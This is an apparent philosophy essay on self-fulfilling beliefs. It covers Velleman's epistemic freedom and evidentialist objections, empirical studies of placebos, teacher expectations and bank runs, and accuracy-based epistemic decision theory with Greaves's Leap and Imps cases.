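Philosophers were arguing about a similar permission long before 2018, mostly for all-or-nothing beliefs. In the 1980s David Velleman called it *epistemic freedom*. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes, 2016) quotes his definition of it as the freedom to affirm any of several incompatible propositions "without risk of being wrong". You have this freedom whenever you know that each of at least two incompatible beliefs would be true if you formed it. In Velleman's example of ordering lunch, you may say you will eat any dish you like, because you will then eat the one you name.

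Velleman is mainly interested in beliefs about one's own actions, since he thinks intentions are beliefs of this kind. He also thinks, as Holton explains in *Free Will XV*, that our ability to correctly affirm any one of several inconsistent propositions sheds light on free will. According to Velleman, we mistake our licence to make different predictions about what we will do for a real openness in the future.

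In one of Velleman's examples, a nurse takes a patient wherever the doctor says the patient will go. Suppose that all the doctor's evidence together proves that the patient is going to the operating theatre, perhaps because he can tell that he is about to say so. One part of that evidence, the fact that the nurse will follow his words, shows that he would be just as correct if he said "the ward". Velleman concludes that the doctor is free to contradict what his evidence as a whole proves.

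Applied to the pill, Velleman's claim means that even a patient who knows she is an incurable doubter, and can predict that she will end up at 0.1, would still be entitled to a credence of 0.9. But he does require evidence that the belief would make itself true. Someone glued to an armchair is not entitled to believe that she will get up and go to bed, because believing it would not make it happen.

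### The evidence comes too late

According to *evidentialism*, only evidence for a proposition can justify believing it. Reaber lists Cian Dorr, Rae Langton, Kieran Setiya and Sarah Paul among the philosophers whose views conflict with Velleman's, because they hold that a rational belief must be formed in response to evidence. Dorr, writing about ethics, says that it is often rational to change your views about one part of the world to fit your views about the rest, but that changing them to fit your desires and feelings is wishful thinking, which is irrational.

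Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, divides Langton's criticism into a worry about whether people can form such beliefs and a worry about whether they should. The second worry concerns *direction of fit*. We are supposed to fit our beliefs to the world, whereas we act on our desires by changing the world to fit them. A patient who believes in a cure in order to bring it about seems to use a belief as if it were a desire.

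Antill (2016) argues persuasively in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* that a belief is correct if it is true, even if it helped to make itself true. If a climber believes he will land a jump safely, and does so because he is confident, his belief is as true as any other.

A more serious objection concerns timing. Antill finds it in a 1971 paper by the philosopher Paul Grice, who imagines that he will go to London only if he accepts that he will go. To have satisfactory evidence that he will go, he would need to know that he accepts it, so he would have to accept it before he had the evidence for it. Other people could observe his belief and infer that he will go, but he cannot reach the belief that way.

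The pill example illustrates the objection. Suppose the patient's credence is 0.1. She knows the response function and that she is a doubter, so all her evidence indicates that her chance of a cure is 0.1. She also knows that her chance would be 0.9 if she trusted the pill, but she can't infer that it is 0.9 unless she already has the trust she is trying to acquire. She can't acquire it in small steps either, because at any credence between 0.1 and 0.5 the evidence would support a lower one, so she has to jump. The response function would support 0.1 just as well as 0.9 once she held it, so it can't be her reason for choosing 0.9, and the only reason she has left is that she wants to get well.

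Even if the belief and the evidence for it arrive at the same instant, the evidence can't be what led her to form the belief, because it consists partly of the fact that she has it. Fernandes similarly objects to Velleman that beliefs like these are at most justified once people have formed them, which doesn't show that people are justified in forming them.

Velleman accepts that the evidence depends on the belief, but denies that this is a problem. Once a person has formed the belief, her evidence is that she holds it and that holding it makes it true. If she lost that evidence, she ought to give up the belief, so she is still answerable to evidence, as believers should be. He regards the demand that evidence come first as a prejudice that philosophers have carried over from ordinary cases to cases where belief affects the facts. The demand makes sense in ordinary cases because an astronomer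 who decides when a comet will return before looking at any evidence will probably be wrong, but a patient who jumps to 0.9 doesn't run that risk.

Reaber adds two considerations on Velleman's side, though he calls neither decisive. First, if your credence is not a fixed point just before the moment when it matters, you will be irrational at that moment unless you move to one, so one would hope that rationality permits the move. Second, it is hard to see what banning such moves would achieve. A ban would not make beliefs truer, more accurate, more reliable or better calibrated, and these are the virtues we would expect to explain the rules of rational belief.

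*Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions* offers a possible answer, which is that epistemic rationality means tracking truths that do not depend on the mind, not only forming true beliefs. The paper argues that self-fulfilling cases differ from others in what they feel like, the norms that guide people as they form beliefs, and their relation to evidence. If this is right, the patient's jump lacks something valuable even though it cannot lead her into error. But she does track one truth that doesn't depend on her present opinion, the response function. She needs good evidence that the pill works for those who trust it and fails for those who don't. She chooses her place on the graph, and there was no mind-independent fact about that place for her to miss.

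The objection from timing is also weaker against someone who has not yet made up her mind. If the patient has never considered the pill before, she has no more evidence for a 0.1 chance than for a 0.9 chance, since her chance will be 0.1 only if she becomes a doubter. If she may not adopt a credence until the evidence supports it, she may adopt neither doubt nor trust, yet she will have some attitude to the pill when she swallows it. The objection is strongest against a settled doubter, whose evidence supports her doubt. Even then, it shows only that she can't reach 0.9 by following her evidence, not that she would be wrong about anything if she got there.

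### Antill's millionaire

Antill reaches a more radical conclusion than Velleman, using an example in which a millionaire offers you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. If you have no other way to become one, you will be right and have evidence for your belief whether you believe that you will be a millionaire or that you won't. Antill thinks that your evidence before you decide doesn't support belief, disbelief or even suspended judgment. It doesn't support suspending judgment because you can work out that, if you do, you will lack the belief and so won't get the money.

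He attributes the puzzle to treating reasoning as a function that takes in evidence and returns a belief, which assumes the evidence is fixed before the reasoning starts. But when the outcome depends on what you conclude, your conclusion is part of the evidence.

The philosopher Rik Peels argues that knowing your belief will come true, whichever you choose, is enough to justify it. This suggests that you may believe whatever benefits you most. Antill disagrees, because he distinguishes acquiring a true belief from believing what is true. An example from Holton's notes illustrates the distinction. A box in the corner contains a square of card, which has whatever colour you believe it to have. You know that any belief you form about its colour will be true, but if someone asks you what colour the card is, this knowledge doesn't give you an answer.

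Antill thinks what he calls *optimistic reasons* can supply the missing answer. A *pragmatic* reason shows that it would be good to have a belief, as when someone offers you a million dollars to believe that pigs can fly. An optimistic reason shows that it would be good if the belief were true. Usually neither kind of reason bears on what is true. But when something is under your control, you can find out what will happen by deciding it, and it makes sense to decide on whatever would be best. If what you believe determines whether you become a millionaire, you can settle that question in the same way. Antill concludes that you ought to believe whatever would be best if true, and that if you don't, your failure is epistemic and not just imprudent.

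This comes close to the best fixed point rule, but the two can disagree. Suppose a researcher pays the patient a sum worth 100 to her for having a credence of 0.1. Her expected utility is then 10 + 100 = 110 at 0.1 and 90 at 0.9, so the best fixed point rule selects 0.1. The payment is a pragmatic reason because it rewards her for being in a certain state of mind without making a cure better or worse. Antill's optimistic reasons still favour trust. His view does more to explain why choosing a belief might count as reasoning about the world, but it is harder to accept that the doubter makes an epistemic mistake, since her credence matches her chance exactly. Any mistake she makes seems to be a failure to look after her own interests.

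Antill returned to these arguments in a 2020 article on epistemic freedom, and Paul Silva published a defence of self-fulfilling beliefs in 2023. The debate overlaps with one about *permissivism*, the view that the same evidence can make more than one attitude rational. In *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, Roeber discusses situations in which a person's total evidence supports believing something and suspending judgment equally well, so that both are permissible. A juror might be in such a situation when a case is balanced. But the juror's belief has no effect on whether the defendant is guilty, so a juror who chooses to believe he is guilty risks being wrong. The patient's freedom to choose is easier to defend because the chance will match whichever belief she chooses.

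### Why updating on evidence does not select a fixed point

Perhaps nobody needs to choose, because a rational person's credences will lead her to one fixed point or another as she learns things. Reaber considers this solution to the fixed point selection problem. According to the standard Bayesian account, before evidence arrives you already have a conditional credence, which is how probable you think something is supposing that the evidence is true. When the evidence arrives, your conditional credence becomes your credence. This is *conditionalisation*, and it suggests that the right fixed point is the one you reach by conditionalising.

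Conditionalising does not help the patient much, because it only returns her own prediction about how she will respond. Before she hears how the pill works, her credence in a cure, conditional on hearing it, depends on how she thinks she would take the news. If she expects to respond with trust, that credence is 0.9, and if she expects to respond with doubt, it is 0.1.

Reaber argues that the answer is also slightly wrong. Suppose a response function's fixed points all lie close to 1/2, but it gives a chance of, say, 0.9 to anyone whose credence is 0. You are 99% sure that if you learned you faced this function, you would irrationally drop your credence to 0 and leave it there. Your credence in the event, conditional on this news, is therefore close to 0.9, and if you conditionalise when the news arrives, you will adopt that credence. But you are almost certain that if you react rationally,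 you will end up at a fixed point, where the chance is close to 1/2. A credence near 0.9 would then be far too high, so conditionalising can't be the rational reaction.

A defender of the standard account could say that the news, as described, was only part of your evidence, and that a complete description of what you learned would include how you were going to react to it. Reaber replies that this makes conditionalisation circular as a method, because you would need to know what credence you were going to adopt before you could work out what credence to adopt. Conditionalisation might still be a constraint, in the sense that a rational change of belief must look afterwards as if you had conditionalised on something, but you couldn't use it to work out which change to make.

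Reaber also considers simple rules, such as taking the fixed point closest to 1/2 or the one furthest from it. These can fail to give an answer, since two fixed points may be equally far from 1/2. There is an argument from accuracy for preferring the furthest, but it depends on how you score accuracy. The rules may also conflict with experience. If you have faced many such cases and always ended up at the fixed point closest to 1/2, you should expect to do so again, and it then seems permissible to stay there, whatever a rule prescribes. Reaber distrusts this argument because someone with a long history of irrationally ending up away from any fixed point could use it to justify doing so again.

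If evidence does not select a fixed point, a rational person may sometimes have to move to one without it. Reaber calls this *spontaneous belief change*. Suppose the patient is about to swallow the pill and thinks there is a 3/4 chance that she will end up trusting it, with a credence of 0.9 in a cure, and a 1/4 chance that she will end up doubting it, with a credence of 0.1. Her credence in a cure should then be 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.7. This is not a fixed point, but it is reasonable as long as she doesn't know which way she will go. As she swallows, her credence jumps to 0.9. Nothing she learned beforehand caused the jump, though it looks from outside as if she had conditionalised on the fact that she would trust the pill. Reaber sees no reason why she couldn't be rational both before and after the jump.

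She might also move to 0.9 earlier, say an hour before taking the pill. That could be rational if she had good reason to think she would stay there, such as a record of not wavering in similar cases. Reaber wonders whether partly spontaneous changes, which evidence triggers but does not determine, might even be common.

### The king's advisor

In Reaber's case King's Advisor, the king of Mars has captured you and made you his "advisor" on whether to execute or release prisoners. Each morning he sends you one prisoner's case history. After you study it, his mind reader measures your credence that the prisoner will be executed, and the king sets the chance of execution equal to that credence. As in Leap, every credence is a fixed point. If you want a prisoner to live, the best credence to have is 0.

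Reaber expects that at first you couldn't make your credences follow your preferences. You would read about a prisoner you pitied and find yourself fearing the worst, which would put him in danger. But after many days you might come to think of yourself as deciding each prisoner's fate as you read. Reaber asks whether you would be right, and whether you would also be choosing what to believe.

Reaber compares this with watching television. You can make yourself believe that you will soon be watching channel seven by pressing 7 on the remote control. Everyone regards this as rational, because you act and then believe what your action has made true. In King's Advisor, no action comes between your preference and your belief. Velleman would ask why that should affect whether the belief is rational. The two cases are even more alike if the king has no mind reader and asks you for your credence,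 knowing that you are honest, because answering is an action. Reaber leaves these questions open.

The evidentialist's objection from timing applies only to the early days, before there is any record. After a hundred mornings on which you pitied a prisoner, became certain of his release and saw him released, you have ordinary evidence that the prisoners you pity go free. You can then predict the next release from that record, as an observer at court could. If your first beliefs were irrational, it is odd that repetition alone could make the later ones rational, since the first were just as accurate. An evidentialist can accept this, because luck can produce the same results as skill. But your early success was not luck in the usual sense, since you knew in advance that whatever credence you had would match the chance.

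### Can anyone believe this way at will?

Boespflug and Jackson (2024) explain in *Doxastic Voluntarism* that philosophers often understand voluntary control over beliefs as *direct* control, the ability to bring something about without having to do anything else. Most people can picture a pine tree in this way, but it is much less clear that they can form a belief in this way. The box with the coloured card is a good test because you know that your belief will be true. Most people could easily imagine that the card is red, but many would still have no opinion about its colour. A prize for a red card would give them a reason to want to believe that it was red, but might not make it any easier to do so.

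Fernandes thinks this is the underlying trouble with Velleman's account. The account presupposes that we at least seem able to form beliefs at will, and it doesn't explain this apparent ability. If we add the apparent ability as a further assumption, it directly explains why we feel free when we make decisions, and epistemic freedom is no longer needed. This is a strong criticism of a theory about the feeling of freedom. The best fixed point rule is not such a theory, so the criticism affects it only insofar as the rule is meant as advice.

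Whether lack of control matters also depends on how strong the rule is. FixDT and Antill's view imply that the doubter is required to trust the pill, which is unfair if people can't choose their beliefs. But if she did trust it, her trust may still be as rational as her doubt. That judgement depends on the credence and the chance that goes with it, not on whether she could have adopted the credence at will.

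People can also influence their beliefs indirectly, but some methods are more respectable than others. The patient might ignore every report of failure until she felt sure of a cure. She could end up with an accurate credence of 0.9, but she would have reached it by mishandling evidence, and the same habit would mislead her about medicines whose effects do not depend on trust. Or she might talk to people who knew how the pill worked, trusted it and recovered. Their reports would be true and would be good evidence about the response function. They wouldn't prove that she would recover too, since that would still depend on how she responded to them, but they might lead her to trust the pill without deceiving herself.

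## How strongly do beliefs change outcomes in practice?

A person can choose between accurate beliefs only if, over some range of credences, the outcome's probability rises at least as fast as the credence. We can estimate the slope of this relationship from an experiment by dividing the change in the outcome's probability by the change in credence that produced it. If encouragement raises patients' average credence in recovery from 0.4 to 0.6, and their recovery rate from 50% to 55%, the slope is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. Few studies allow this calculation, because researchers usually change what people hear and measure the outcome without measuring credence. Those who do ask about beliefs tend to ask how much improvement people expect, rather than how likely they think recovery is.

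Even without measured credences, the size of belief's effect on the chance limits how far apart accurate credences can be. An accurate credence is a fixed point of the response function, so it must be one of the chances the function can produce. If belief can move the chance only between 0.45 and 0.60, every accurate credence lies in that range. There might be several, but the highest would be at most 15 percentage points above the lowest.

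### Placebos that patients know to be placebos

Researchers call a pill like the one in the earlier example an *open-label placebo*. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 randomised trials with 4,648 participants. Of these trials, 23 tested patients with conditions such as back pain, hay fever and depression. The other 37 mostly tested healthy volunteers, for example on how upset they felt after looking at distressing pictures. The comparison groups received no treatment, their usual treatment, a place on a waiting list, or the same placebo with an explanation that drew attention away from its purpose.

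On average, people who took the placebo did 0.35 standard deviations better than the comparison group. If results follow a bell curve, and people count as improved when they do better than the typical member of the comparison group, then 50% of the comparison group improve and about 64% of the placebo group do, a difference of 14 percentage points. For patients alone, the effect was 0.47 standard deviations, or about 18 points.

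The imaginary pill has a far stronger effect. Raising the chance of a cure from 0.1 to 0.9 corresponds to about 2.6 standard deviations. Even the weaker pill, which left the patient only one accurate credence, raised the chance from 0.34 to 0.66, which corresponds to about 0.8 standard deviations.

The real benefit may also be smaller than 14 points. Fendel and colleagues found an effect of 0.39 on self-reported outcomes but only 0.09 on objective measures, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants knew whether they had received a placebo, so some may have given more favorable reports because they had been treated. But there were few objective measurements, and only five came from trials with patients. Most of the trials had fewer than 100 participants, and the reviewers rated only two of the 60 as having a low risk of bias.

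The slope could still be 1. A 14-point benefit would give that slope if the placebo and the talk that came with it raised people's credence in improvement by only 14 points. Participants in these trials often report low expectations, so a small rise is possible. We still need to know whether their expectations produced any of the benefit.

### Do patients' expectations carry the effect?

Most trials use a standard explanation: placebo effects are powerful, the body responds to placebos automatically, a positive attitude is not necessary, and taking the pills as directed is important. The claim about attitude contradicts the premise of the imaginary pill, which works only for people who trust it.

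Fendel and colleagues compared trials that included at least one of these encouraging statements with trials that gave a plain explanation. The average effect was 0.38 with the encouraging statements and 0.11 with the plain explanation. This would be a difference of about 10 percentage points, but it was not statistically significant, and only eight comparisons used the plain explanation.

Trials that vary the explanation given to patients are more informative, because the patients are otherwise alike. In *Why do open-label placebos work?*, Schaefer, Sahin and Berstecher (2018) gave 46 people with allergies either open-label placebos or no pills, and tried to create positive expectations in half of them. After two weeks, symptoms had improved more in the placebo groups, but the attempt to raise expectations had made no difference. With about a dozen people in each of the four groups, the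 trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In a larger experiment that measured participants' beliefs, Schaefer, Liedtke and Enge (2025, *Roles of administration route, expectation, and belief in placebos*) showed distressing pictures to 122 healthy adults. Half then received a saltwater nasal spray labelled as a placebo, and were told that it would reduce their distress if they believed it would. The others received the same spray but were told that it would improve physiological measurements. Distress fell more in the placebo group, but people who had expected more from the spray did not benefit more. Belief in open-label placebos did predict the benefit in an exploratory analysis that adjusted for age and gender. However, the researchers asked about this belief at the end, when people who felt less upset had a reason to think the spray had worked.

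Other trials do find a link between expectations and benefit. In *Open-Label Placebo Effects on Psychological and Physical Well-Being*, participants' expectations were high just after they learned about open-label placebos and lower just before they started taking them. Only the later expectations predicted how much they benefited. In *Open-Label-Placebos can reduce pain, but not indigestion during gluten challenge*, people with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, had less pain if they expected the placebo to help. These correlations among people who all took placebos don't show that expectations caused the improvement, because someone who rightly senses that she is getting better will also expect to improve.

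The review *Placebo, nocebo* distinguishes expectation, which involves thinking a good outcome fairly likely, from hope, which people can have even when they think it very unlikely. Interviews with patients in one trial suggested that hope, rather than expectation, might produce the benefit. If so, a hopeful patient with a credence of 0.1 could benefit as much as one with a credence of 0.9. Her response function would be flat, so she wouldn't need to change her credence to get the benefit.

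### Teachers' expectations

*Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) describes an experiment by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson. They told teachers at a Californian elementary school that a test had identified about a fifth of the pupils as likely to make rapid progress, but they had picked these pupils at random. Among the 320 children they retested a year later, the named pupils had gained an average of 12.2 IQ points and the others 8.4. The difference of 3.8 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 10 percentage points on the measure used above. Nearly all of it came from the two youngest grades, which had few named pupils, and the psychologist Robert Thorndike objected that the test was unreliable for children of that age.

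Stephen Raudenbush's 1984 review of 18 later experiments found that giving teachers false information about pupils had an effect mainly when the teachers had known the pupils for no more than a couple of weeks. After that, teachers seem to trust their own impressions. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded in a 2005 review that self-fulfilling prophecies occur in classrooms but their effects are usually small, and that teachers' expectations predict results mostly because they are accurate.

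*Teacher Expectations Matter* (Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang, 2020) comes close to measuring the slope. It uses a national American survey in which two teachers each gave their expectations for the same tenth-grade student. Because the student's ability and family are the same for both teachers, the paper uses their disagreements to isolate the effect of expectations. It estimates an *elasticity* of 0.12, which means that a 10% rise in a teacher's expectation that a student will complete college raises the student's chance of doing so by about 1.2%.

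At a fixed point the elasticity equals the slope, because the credence and the chance are the same number. If a student has an even chance and the teacher knows it, raising the teacher's credence from 0.50 to 0.55 would raise the chance to about 0.506. This slope of 0.12 is about an eighth of what a choice between accurate beliefs requires. The estimate is uncertain because teachers named the level of education they expected the student to reach, so the researchers had to infer probabilities from yes-or-no answers. Also, if one teacher knew something important about the student that the other had missed, part of the estimated effect would reflect that knowledge.

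### Confidence before a task

Confident people tend to do better at most things, but we can infer little about the response function from this. Suppose confidence has no effect on whether a climber makes a jump, and a strong climber has a 0.9 chance of making it while a weak climber has a 0.3 chance. If both judge their chances accurately, a graph of success against confidence will still have a slope of exactly 1. Experimenters therefore need to change people's confidence without changing their ability.

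Weinberg, Gould and Jackson manipulated participants' confidence in "Expectations and Performance" (1979), using a test of how long people could hold out a leg. Some participants thought their opponent had a knee injury, and others thought he was a university athlete. The first group held on longer. But the experimenters had arranged for everyone to lose, so the extra confidence increased effort without affecting the chance of winning.

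Confidence can also hurt performance. In an experiment published in 2002, Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues raised the self-efficacy (belief in one's ability to do a task) of 43 of 87 students playing a logic game. Those students did worse in the next round. A second experiment suggested that overconfidence led players to make logical mistakes. Over that range of confidence, the slope was negative, as in Promotion.

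In "(Too) Optimistic About Optimism" (2015), Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore compared the effects of optimism with the effects people expect it to have. They found that optimism made participants persist for longer but improved their performance less than other people predicted. James's climber might be an exception, since fear can ruin a jump in a way it can't ruin a test. No one could ethically test this, and results from leg-holding and logic games are weak evidence about the climber's case.

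### Bank runs

When many people share a belief, its effects can be much larger. The standard example is Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 model of bank runs, and *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) gives a simple version. Suppose a bank has 20 in cash and 80 in loans, and owes its depositors 90. If the depositors wait, the borrowers repay the 80 and the bank can pay everyone. If all the depositors ask for their money today, the bank runs out of cash after paying 20, and a receiver takes over the loans. If the loans lose a fifth of their value in the process, the receiver has 64 to pay the remaining 70.

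In a bank run, a depositor who joins gets back 93% of her money on average, because she might reach the counter before the cash runs out, while one who waits gets 91%. If depositors who wait earn 2% interest when there is no run, withdrawing is better for anyone whose credence in a run is above about 0.5. So if every depositor has the same credence, the chance of a run jumps from 0 to 1 when that credence passes about 0.5. Either prediction, "there will be a run" or "there will be no run", is therefore accurate if all the depositors believe it.

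This doesn't give any one depositor a choice. If she is one of ten thousand and becomes calm while the others panic, the bank still fails. The response function for her own credence is almost flat, at a height that depends on what the other depositors do. The function is steep for a credence that all the depositors share, but none of them can adopt a shared credence alone.

The steepness also depends on the bank's health. With these numbers, belief matters only if the loans will repay between 87.5% and about 109% of what the bank lent. Below that range the bank fails even if everyone trusts it, and above it the bank survives even a run. In a version of the model where each depositor has slightly different private information about the loans, some solvent banks still fail in panics. But that version has only one equilibrium, so even as a group, the depositors have only one accurate set of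 beliefs to choose from.

Correia and colleagues reviewed about 160 years of American bank failures and concluded that runs rarely destroyed solvent banks. Before deposit insurance, the creditors of failed banks recovered about 75% of what they were owed on average, even when there had been a run. In the model, recovery from a solvent bank could be that low only if receivership destroyed at least a quarter of the value of its loans. Merton's story of a sound bank ruined by rumour is set in 1932. The economists Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason studied a real panic in Chicago in June of that year. They found runs on both solvent and insolvent banks, but concluded that the general runs had not caused solvent banks to fail.

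Solvent banks often survived runs because other banks lent to them, investors put in new money, or they suspended withdrawals. So the chance of a run may depend strongly on what depositors believe, even if the chance of failure does not.

### How much of a run feeds on itself?

Some economists have tried to separate withdrawals caused by bad news from withdrawals caused by the expectation that others will withdraw. Their results give a rough estimate of the slope b, the extra amount investors withdraw for each dollar they expect others to withdraw. If their expectations are accurate, b is also the share of total withdrawals that comes from expectations. For example, if bad news alone makes investors withdraw $60 and b is 0.4, they withdraw $100 in total, of which $40 comes from expectations.

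Foley-Fisher, Narajabad and Verani (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Runs*, studied an $18 billion run on American life insurers by institutional investors in 2007–8. They compared insurers whose debts gave investors stronger or weaker reasons to worry about what other investors would do, and estimated that self-fulfilling expectations accounted for at least 40% of the run. On the simple reading above, that is a slope of at least 0.4. If the slope is close to 0.4, expectations made the run much worse, but only one expectation would have been accurate. In the example, investors who expected no withdrawals would have seen 60, those who expected 200 would have seen 140, and only those who expected 100 would have been right.

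*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Artavanis, Paravisini and colleagues, 2022) uses daily records from a large Greek bank to study early withdrawals. In December 2014, a surprise announcement raised the prospect of a radical left-wing government whose policies might reduce the value of deposits. That government could not take office for about six weeks, so its policies did not threaten fixed-term deposits that matured before then. The holders of those deposits could still lose money if other depositors withdrew so much that the bank ran out of money, and their early withdrawals rose by 70% compared with quiet times. The direct threat from the policies added another 200% among people whose deposits matured later.

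If depositors expected the full rise of 270%, the slope is 70/270, or about 0.26. It would be higher if many deposits matured within the six weeks, because the total rise would then have been smaller. The researchers inferred depositors' motives from when their deposits matured, and did not ask them what they expected. Both estimates are averages, and an average slope can be below 1 even if the slope exceeds 1 over a short range.

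### A music market turned upside down

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether making a song falsely appear popular could make it popular. Their 12,207 participants visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. About 2,200 of them established which songs were popular. Salganik and Watts then divided later visitors among copies of the website. One copy showed the true download counts. Two others showed the counts in reverse, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular and vice versa.

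The false ranking became at least partly true for most songs, because visitors downloaded songs that seemed popular and neglected the others. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the reversed ranking as a whole was not a fixed point. Visitors to the reversed markets also downloaded fewer songs overall. Salganik and Watts changed what visitors saw but did not measure how popular they believed each song was, so the experiment doesn't provide a slope in units of credence.

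*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers a plausible explanation for the recovery. Many people may follow the crowd while a substantial number choose what they think is best. The second group's choices make the better option look a little more popular, which persuades some of the followers, and this repeats until the better option takes the lead. A good song with a falsely low count is therefore more popular among new visitors than its displayed popularity. The graph is above the diagonal there, so the low count cannot last. A mediocre song has fewer independent admirers to correct a false count. Its false popularity may be a second fixed point, or it may have been fading too slowly for the experiment to detect.

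## Does the aim of accuracy settle which belief to hold?

The argument for choosing among accurate beliefs by their consequences depends on the assumption that no other standard of rational belief favours one of them. Closeness to the truth might be such a standard, because it requires more than matching the chance. A credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads matches the chance, but it will be half-way from the truth however the coin lands. A credence of 0.99 in an event with a chance of 0.99 also matches, and it will nearly always be almost exactly right. Someone who could choose between these two situations and cared only about being close to the truth would choose 0.99.

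### Treating a belief as an act

Hilary Greaves, who devised Promotion and Leap, developed this idea in a 2013 paper, "Epistemic Decision Theory". Ordinary decision theory ranks acts by the expected value of their outcomes. Greaves treats adopting a credence as an act and judges its outcome only by how close the person's credences are to the truth. Her approach need not assume that people can believe at will. Carr notes in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that we can read such theories as evaluating a believer from outside, not as instructing her.

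Squared distance can measure closeness to the truth here, as it did earlier for credences in the liar. Under this *quadratic scoring rule*, also called the Brier score, a credence of q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the proposition is true and q² if it is false. For a credence of 0.8, the penalty is 0.04 if the proposition is true and 0.64 if it is false. The score is minus the penalty, so the best possible score is 0.

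If the chance of the proposition is c, the expected penalty is c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q². A little algebra turns this into

(q − c)² + c(1 − c).

The first term is the squared gap between credence and chance. The second depends only on how unpredictable the event is, falling from 1/4 when the chance is 1/2 to 0 as the chance approaches 0 or 1. Belief has no effect on c for the comet or the lottery, so a believer can only close the gap by setting q = c. This is why the quadratic rule is a *proper scoring rule*, one whose expected value is best when the credence equals the chance. But if c is f(q), a believer can also improve her expected score by adopting a credence that makes the event more predictable.

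In Promotion, the candidate's chance is 1 − q, so her expected score is −(1 − q)³ − q³. This is −1 if her credence is 0 or 1, because she is then certain of the wrong thing, and it peaks at −1/4 when her credence is 1/2, which is also the fixed point. In Leap, the jumper's chance equals his credence, so every credence is a fixed point, and his expected score is −q(1 − q). This is lowest, at −1/4, when his credence is 1/2, and highest, at 0, when his credence is 0 or 1. A jumper who wanted only to be accurate would therefore be certain that he was going to land safely or certain that he was going to fall.

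### What accuracy implies for the patient

The patient with the pill has fixed points at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, where her expected penalties are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09. No credence has an expected penalty below 0.09. So accuracy rules out 0.5, but it gives her no reason to be fairly sure of recovering (0.9) rather than fairly sure of staying ill (0.1), since both are equally close to the truth on average.

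The tie depends on the symmetry of the numbers. Suppose a different pill cured 5% of the patients who doubted it and 80% of those who trusted it, with fixed points at 0.05 and 0.8. The expected penalties would be 0.0475 for doubt and 0.16 for trust, so a patient who aimed only for accuracy would have to doubt the pill. Doing so would lower her chance of a cure by 75 percentage points to improve the expected accuracy of her prediction.

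### Is it irrational to be unsure?

Reaber considers whether the preference for extreme fixed points is just a product of the scoring rule. As long as a credence of 1/2 is equally accurate whether the proposition is true or false, any rule that respects the Principal Principle favours fixed points further from 1/2. A very cautious rule might penalise a credence of 0.99 in a falsehood so heavily that 1/2 had the better expected score even when the chance was 0.99. But that rule would also favour 1/2 for an ordinary event whose chance was 0.99 whatever anyone believed, which would violate the Principal Principle, since it requires a credence of 0.99 in that case.

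He is still reluctant to accept the result. He likes the general idea of basing the norms of belief on accuracy, but finds it implausible, at least at first sight, that rationality requires people to pick extreme fixed points.

Greaves finds it intuitive that only credences of 0 and 1 are rational in Leap. Carr disagrees and gives three reasons, using a version in which a yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. First, you might have good evidence, from experience or even a brain scan, that you stay uncertain in such situations. Second, the teacher's information is symmetrical between success and failure, which makes a credence of 1/2 seem at least permissible. Third, it would be odd for the same evidence to support certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

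The appeal to self-knowledge would help someone whose credence was 0.7, though the appeal to symmetry would not. If she had been 0.7 confident before each of a hundred earlier handstands and had managed about seventy of them, a credence of 0.7 in the next one would fit her record and match her chance of success, so it is hard to see what she would be getting wrong.

### When a known mismatch scores better

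In Leap, accuracy only narrows down the fixed points. In other cases it favours a credence that is not a fixed point at all.

With the boss who barely notices mild confidence, the candidate's chance of promotion is 1 − q², and her only fixed point is about 0.618. Her expected penalty is 2q³ − 2q + 1, which is 0.236 at the fixed point but falls to a minimum of 0.230 when q is about 0.577. To be as accurate as possible, she would have to be 0.577 confident that she will be promoted, while knowing that this credence makes her chance 0.667.

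This happens because a small gap between credence and chance adds only its square to the expected penalty, so a gap of 0.01 adds 0.0001. Moving the chance away from 1/2 reduces the other term roughly in proportion to the move. So wherever f has a nonzero slope at a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, some nearby credence has a better expected score, except perhaps when the fixed point is exactly 1/2.

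Even a credence of 1/2 does not always minimize the expected penalty. The weaker pill, which raised the chance of a cure from 0.34 to 0.66, has a single fixed point at 0.5, where the expected penalty is 0.25. A patient with a credence of 0.7 has a 0.66 chance of a cure and an expected penalty of 0.226. By symmetry, a credence of 0.3 has the same expected penalty. If accuracy is the goal, she should knowingly be slightly too confident or slightly too pessimistic.

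### The imps and their bribe

With several propositions, the conflict can become extreme. In Greaves's case Imps, Emily is walking through a garden and can plainly see a child in front of her. In a nearby summerhouse, n other children can read her mind. Each of them will come out to play with a chance of 1 − q/2, where q is her credence that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain that there is, each of the others has a 1/2 chance of coming out, and a credence of 1/2 that each will do so has the best expected accuracy. If she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her, all the others will come out, and she can be certain of that as well.

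Suppose that, for any q, she matches the chance for each summerhouse child. Her expected penalty for each of them is then (q/2)(1 − q/2). Her penalty for the child in front of her is (1 − q)², since that child really is there. The total simplifies to

1 + (n/4 − 1)(2q − q²).

The factor 2q − q² rises from 0 to 1 as q does. With fewer than four children in the summerhouse, n/4 − 1 is negative, so the total penalty is lowest when Emily fully believes what she sees. With exactly four, the total is 1 whatever q is. With more than four, the total is lowest when q = 0. For ten children, the total is 2.5 if she believes what she sees, all of it from her uncertainty about the ten children, and 1 if she disbelieves it, all of it from that one false belief.

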